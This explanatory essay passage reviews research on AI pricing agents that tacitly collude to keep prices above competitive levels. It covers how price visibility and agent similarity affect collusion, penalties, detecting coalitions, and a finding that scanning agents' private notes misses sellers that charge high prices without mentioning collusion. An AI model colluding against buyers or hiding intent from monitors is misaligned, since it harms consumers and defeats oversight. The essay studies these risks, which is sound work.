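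Hiding prices from rival sellers should make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much a seller must value future rounds to keep colluding. If the others had only a 50% chance of noticing a price cut, the seller would need to value the next round at about 70% of this one. In the paper's experiments with two sellers, prices were 22% above the competitive level when both could see past prices, but 7% above it when only one could. Closing the listings board might therefore do more to prevent collusion than closing the private channel, although buyers need to see the prices too.

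### Does it matter that the agents are alike?

Copies of one model tend to choose alike, so they can arrive at a common price without persuasion. Their similarity can also end cooperation suddenly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, the agents all settled on one strategy and then all defected at the same time.

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers and how alike they were. They gave each seller a written instruction about how much to value future profits.

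| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that ignores the future | 10% |
| One language model, one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The paper concludes that differences in patience weaken collusion. But two agents that both ignored the future charged the competitive price, so 10% is about halfway between the results for the two pairs with matching patience. The lower price may therefore be due to one seller's impatience, not to the difference between the sellers.

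Mixing models from different companies is not a reliable remedy either. Lee measured profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the most the sellers could earn together. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79 and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.72, but two of each scored higher, at 0.92. On average, mixed markets scored 0.31 and markets of copies scored 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A market with four different models scored only 0.02, but that result is uncertain after allowing for the number of mixtures tested.

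*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found high prices even in markets where the cheapest seller gets every sale and competition should be harshest. The paper avoids calling this "collusion" because of the word's legal meaning, and warns that auditors need to examine how companies deploy an agent as well as its prompt and underlying model.

### Penalties and detection

Telling agents not to collude seems to achieve little without enforcement. *Institutional AI* (2026) rated the severity of collusion in simulated markets, with 90 runs for each set of rules. The average rating was 3.10 with no rule, 3.02 with a written prohibition and 1.82 with enforced penalties.

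*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the aim of such penalties as making collusion less profitable than compliance. In Lee's market, collusion earns each seller an extra 0.12 per round, so if an authority catches it in one round out of ten, the fine must exceed 1.2. The paper also lists leniency and rewards for whistleblowers, which are in effect side payments for leaving the coalition.

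An authority can fine only the coalitions it detects. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, looked for agreements in the private messages of people playing *Diplomacy* online. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the places that two players mention.
2. A smaller language model, trained on human games, predicts each unit's next move with and without the conversation.
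3. A classifier uses the change in those predictions to judge whether the players agreed on a move.
4. The program estimates whether they will keep the agreement, based on its value to each player and each player's likely confidence in the other.

In tests on five hand-labelled games, the first three steps found 48% of the agreements, and 63% of the agreements they reported were real. GPT-4o on its own found about as many, but only 26% of its reports were real. At the same rates, an observer using the three steps would find 480 of 1,000 real agreements and also report about 280 that didn't exist.

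The last step did better. It ranked each agreement in a larger set, which the program had labelled itself, against other orders the same units could have received. Agreements the players kept came first 74% of the time, while those they broke came first 26% of the time.

The method needs access to all private messages and assumes that players make no agreements elsewhere. It also needs many human games for training, and artificial agents may negotiate differently from people. Above all, it can't detect a coalition whose members never exchange messages.

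Reading each agent's private notes may not solve that problem. The sellers in Lee's markets wrote themselves a short plan every round. GPT-5 nano mentioned collusion in 0.1% of its notes, yet four copies of it charged an average of 2.62, above the 2.05 that would have maximised their joint profit. A DeepSeek model mentioned collusion in 34% of its notes, the most of any model, but four copies of it charged an average of 1.51. An authority that searched the notes for mentions of collusion would have investigated the DeepSeek sellers, even though the GPT-5 nano sellers charged more.

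### The same rule can protect a cartel

A rule that makes a useful team hard to leave does the same for a harmful one. In the three-agent job, A and B could sign a contract under which either would owe the other 50 points for leaving. C would then have to offer B more than 100 points to leave A, which is more than the job is worth. Sellers could sign the same kind of contract against undercutting. In Lee's market, a penalty of 0.2 would be more than a seller could gain by undercutting in a single round, so prices would stay high even if none of the sellers cared about the future.

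Measures against cartels can also damage useful teams. A reward for betraying a cartel would tempt a member of a useful team to betray it too, much as C's offer tempts B. Hiding agents' actions from one another makes it harder for cartel members to police each other, but it may also prevent a useful team from enforcing its contracts.

The theorem on contracts doesn't resolve this conflict, because the contracts it describes maximise the total reward of the agents in the game and ignore everyone outside it. Under the demand formula in Lee's market, when the price rises from the competitive level to the most profitable one, the four sellers gain about 0.48 per round and the buyers lose about 0.66. If the buyers also had to accept the contract, the sellers' gain would be too small to compensate them.

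Giving thousands of buyers a veto would be impractical, because any one of them could block every contract. An operator could instead refuse to enforce contracts about prices but still enforce those that keep a useful team together. A cartel would then have no enforceable price contract, but sellers that can match prices on a public board may not need one.
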